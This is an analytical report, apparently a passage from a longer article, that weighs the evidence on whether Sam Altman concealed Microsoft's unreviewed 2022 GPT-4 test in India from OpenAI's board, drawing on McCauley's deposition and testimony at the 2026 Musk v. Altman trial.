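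Coverage of the investigation is also inconsistent about what Microsoft tested. Madhyamam calls it GPT-4, while some other coverage calls it an early version of ChatGPT. People close to the project have used the names just as loosely. According to a draft book chapter co-written by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Altman was at a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022 to demonstrate "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". ChatGPT did not come out until that November, and it then ran on GPT-3.5.

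"GPT-4" is the better name for what Microsoft tested in India. Calling it ChatGPT could lead readers to confuse the test with the directors' separate complaint about the ChatGPT launch.

### McCauley's answer under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued the company in February 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Lawyers in the case, *Musk v. Altman*, took McCauley's deposition in 2025, and the court unsealed parts of it before the trial.

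In the excerpt that Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley whether each of six incidents had contributed to the board's decision to fire Altman:

- Altman's "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements
- his failure to disclose the India test
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
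- his false claim that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board
- his false claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review

McCauley agreed to all six. The question about India described a GPT-4 test that went ahead "without joint safety board review", and she answered only "Yes."

That answer is the best evidence so far that the directors held the India test against Altman. McCauley gave it under oath and under her own name, and she was one of the directors who fired him.

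The testimony is much weaker evidence about what happened in 2022. The lawyer wrote the description of the test, and McCauley only agreed with it. The published excerpt doesn't cover how she found out, whether she asked Altman about the test afterwards, or whether he had known about it. The phrase "failure to disclose" presupposes that he had something to disclose. McCauley added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect" when discussing GPT-4 Turbo, but she mentioned no document about India.

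McCauley's testimony may not be independent of Hagey's account either. The lawyer's list closely resembles the complaints in the *Wall Street Journal* excerpt of March 2025, and the lawyers may have taken some of their questions from it. If McCauley was one of Hagey's sources, the book, the magazine investigation and the deposition could all come from her memory of one conversation. The employee who spoke to her remains unnamed and, as far as the coverage shows, has not given their own account.

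### India at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted about three weeks. The India test came up on Thursday 7 May, when Musk's side presented three witnesses on safety and governance.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the India test mattered because of the precedent it set, not because the model was especially dangerous. She was not particularly hostile to OpenAI. According to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report, she said that Musk's company, xAI, probably took a worse approach to safety. In 2023 she had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

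Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to the Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Her testimony suggests that the review process itself still needed work. If the reviews were still fairly slapdash in 2022, skipping one may have made little practical difference to safety, but the directors would still have learned from it that Microsoft could ignore the arrangement.

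Campbell could explain why the precedent mattered, but she had been neither a director nor an executive. One of OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question after an objection. The question was rude, but her distance from the board does limit what she can add here. The reports of her testimony include nothing about what Altman knew or told the directors.

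The jury also heard from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the required safety review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer replied, according to SarkariForms.

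Piedmont Exedra explained that Schizer's job was to give opinions on facts that Molo still had to prove. He could tell the jury how a nonprofit's board should regard a chief executive who hid such a test, but he did not know whether Altman had done so.

Altman testified on 12 May. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy and confronted him with accusations by Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, some of which concerned OpenAI's safety processes. Altman acknowledged "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" but disputed Molo's descriptions of what the witnesses had said.

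Molo also brought up the *New Yorker* investigation, which would have been a natural moment to ask about India. His question was instead about the article's general portrayal of Altman as dishonest, according to a later part of the Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers objected, and after more than ten minutes on the people who had called Altman a liar, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wanted Molo to move on.

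Reporters covering the testimony live may have left out a question about India that a full transcript would show. If Molo did not ask one, he missed an obvious opportunity to ask Altman, under oath, whether he knew about the test before the board met. A former director had already testified that the test contributed to Altman's dismissal.

Microsoft's witnesses could also have helped, since Microsoft had run the test in India. Nadella testified, as did Kevin Scott, who had been at the August 2022 dinner. KTVU's notes on Scott's testimony cover Microsoft's early caution about OpenAI and its reasons for investing, but not the Bing test. Microsoft's lawyers spent much of the trial asking witnesses whether Microsoft had been present at the events they described, which amused Robertson and colleagues.

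The judge had also discouraged lawyers from spending time on safety. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them early on (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Musk's claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the India test was relevant mainly as an example of how OpenAI's managers treated its nonprofit board.

### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

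Business Insider's report of McCauley's testimony seems to merge two events. In the SarkariForms copy, McCauley says Altman wrongly claimed the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review "before its launch in India". Nothing else in the coverage connects GPT-4 Turbo with India. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, in November 2023, about a year after the India test.

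The mistake may have arisen because the deposition's questions about India and GPT-4 Turbo came in the same short series and both mentioned a safety board's review. A reporter taking notes from a video could easily have combined them. If so, the jury probably did hear McCauley's answer about India, even though the other reports of her testimony omit it.

Murati gave the fullest sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. As Peters reported, she testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model through the DSB as a precaution. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said "No."

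| | India test | GPT-4 Turbo dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2022 | 2023 |
| Company releasing the model | Microsoft, through Bing | OpenAI |
| Complaint about Altman | He did not tell the directors about the test | He told Murati something false about the lawyers' advice |
| DSB review | Missing when the test began | Murati said she made sure it happened |
| Evidence against Altman | McCauley's word that he failed to disclose it | Murati's testimony, and screenshots the directors saw |

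The evidence in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute is much better than the evidence about the India test. Murati was a party to the conversation, she checked the claim with the person who would know, and the directors saw something in writing. Altman could have misunderstood the legal advice, but it is clear what he allegedly said and to whom. It is not known whether he was aware of the India test at all.

Accounts still differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped its review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo said Altman released the model without one, but Murati testified that she sent it to the DSB. The review might have come after the release, or Molo might have overstated his case. The judge instructed the jury that lawyers' statements are not facts, so Murati's sworn account deserves more weight.

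No witness is reported to have accused Altman of inventing legal advice to get an unreviewed model into India, though a reader who confuses the two events could conclude that he did. The complaint about GPT-4 Turbo is better supported, but it can't establish that he concealed the India test. It does make it easier to believe that he was careless or evasive about the DSB.

### How much the test counted in the removal

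A good deal happened between the hallway conversation and Altman's dismissal most of a year later.

In her deposition, as Heath quotes it, Toner described an attempt in April 2023 to remove Adam D'Angelo from the board. D'Angelo had become a more active director after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large because a Quora product used several companies' language models. Toner replied that this did not meet the standard they had agreed on, and Brockman then offered a different reason. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse.

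She also testified that Altman wanted to contribute to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. She recalled the proposed amount as several hundred thousand dollars. Altman dropped the idea after three directors objected. The discovery about the Startup Fund, Altman's alleged lie about McCauley and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute followed later in 2023.

Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" led to the firing, rather than any single action, according to Robertson and colleagues. She said the process started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. That would date them to roughly the time of the India test, but the coverage doesn't connect the two.

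Other accounts of the removal do not mention India. Field and Lopatto (2026), also writing for the Verge's live coverage, summarised the evidence as mainly about the Startup Fund, along with the quarrel over Toner's paper, the complaints from Murati and Sutskever, and the ChatGPT launch.

Shivon Zilis, who was on the board in late 2022 and left in 2023 before Altman was dismissed, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without notice. She said this was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. She also worried about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. None of the reports of her testimony mentions India.

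Zilis has four children with Musk, and his lawyers called her as a witness, so she had no obvious reason to protect Altman. The simplest explanation is that the India test made less of an impression on her than ChatGPT did. McCauley may also never have told her about the test, or nobody may have asked her about it. Either of the first two explanations would suggest that the directors did not treat the test as a crisis at the time.

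The India test was therefore probably a real but fairly small cause of Altman's removal. McCauley listed five other incidents, including two in which Altman made false statements about safety approvals. The board would very likely have removed him even if Microsoft had waited for the DSB.

The test may have mattered more for how the directors interpreted later events. Three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews: the enhancements, India and GPT-4 Turbo. By the time of the GPT-4 Turbo screenshots in 2023, McCauley already knew about the other two. A director who didn't might have attributed the screenshots to a misunderstanding with a lawyer. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, as quoted by Piedmont Exedra.

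One reason for caution is that the lawyer supplied the list and, in the published excerpt, did not ask McCauley to rank the items on it. People who have made a controversial decision also tend to find more reasons for it afterwards, so the India test could have become more prominent in her memory after the firing than it was in the months before.

### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

Responding to the former directors, Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU. He said he had held the Startup Fund temporarily for tax reasons, but the coverage includes no similarly specific explanation for the India test. "Misunderstandings" could include an honest failure to mention the test, but the word is too broad to show whether he meant that.

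OpenAI's lawyers had more success challenging how the board had reached its decision. Toner was asked about the directors' process under cross-examination, and Field and Lopatto reported that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had taken no input from Microsoft. Murati, despite her own complaints about Altman, agreed that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

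This criticism is serious in the case of the India test. Altman could have said whether he knew about the test, and Microsoft could have said whom it had told at OpenAI. The directors apparently counted Altman's silence against him without getting either answer. They might reply that they no longer believed his explanations and that asking Microsoft would have alerted him, but asking in early 2023, when they were not yet planning to dismiss him, would have been much less risky.

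OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on its board, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience doesn't include the India test.

In their closing argument, OpenAI's lawyers focused on Musk. They said he had placed no restrictions on his donations, had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control, and had sued too late. They could make these arguments without rebutting McCauley's account of the India test.

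On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims after the legal time limit, which was two or three years depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case. She had said before the trial that it was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", but because the claims were filed too late, the jurors did not have to decide whether they believed McCauley or Altman.

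The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman kept the India test from the board. Musk said he would appeal, but an appeal would presumably be about whether he sued in time, not what Altman knew in the winter of 2022.
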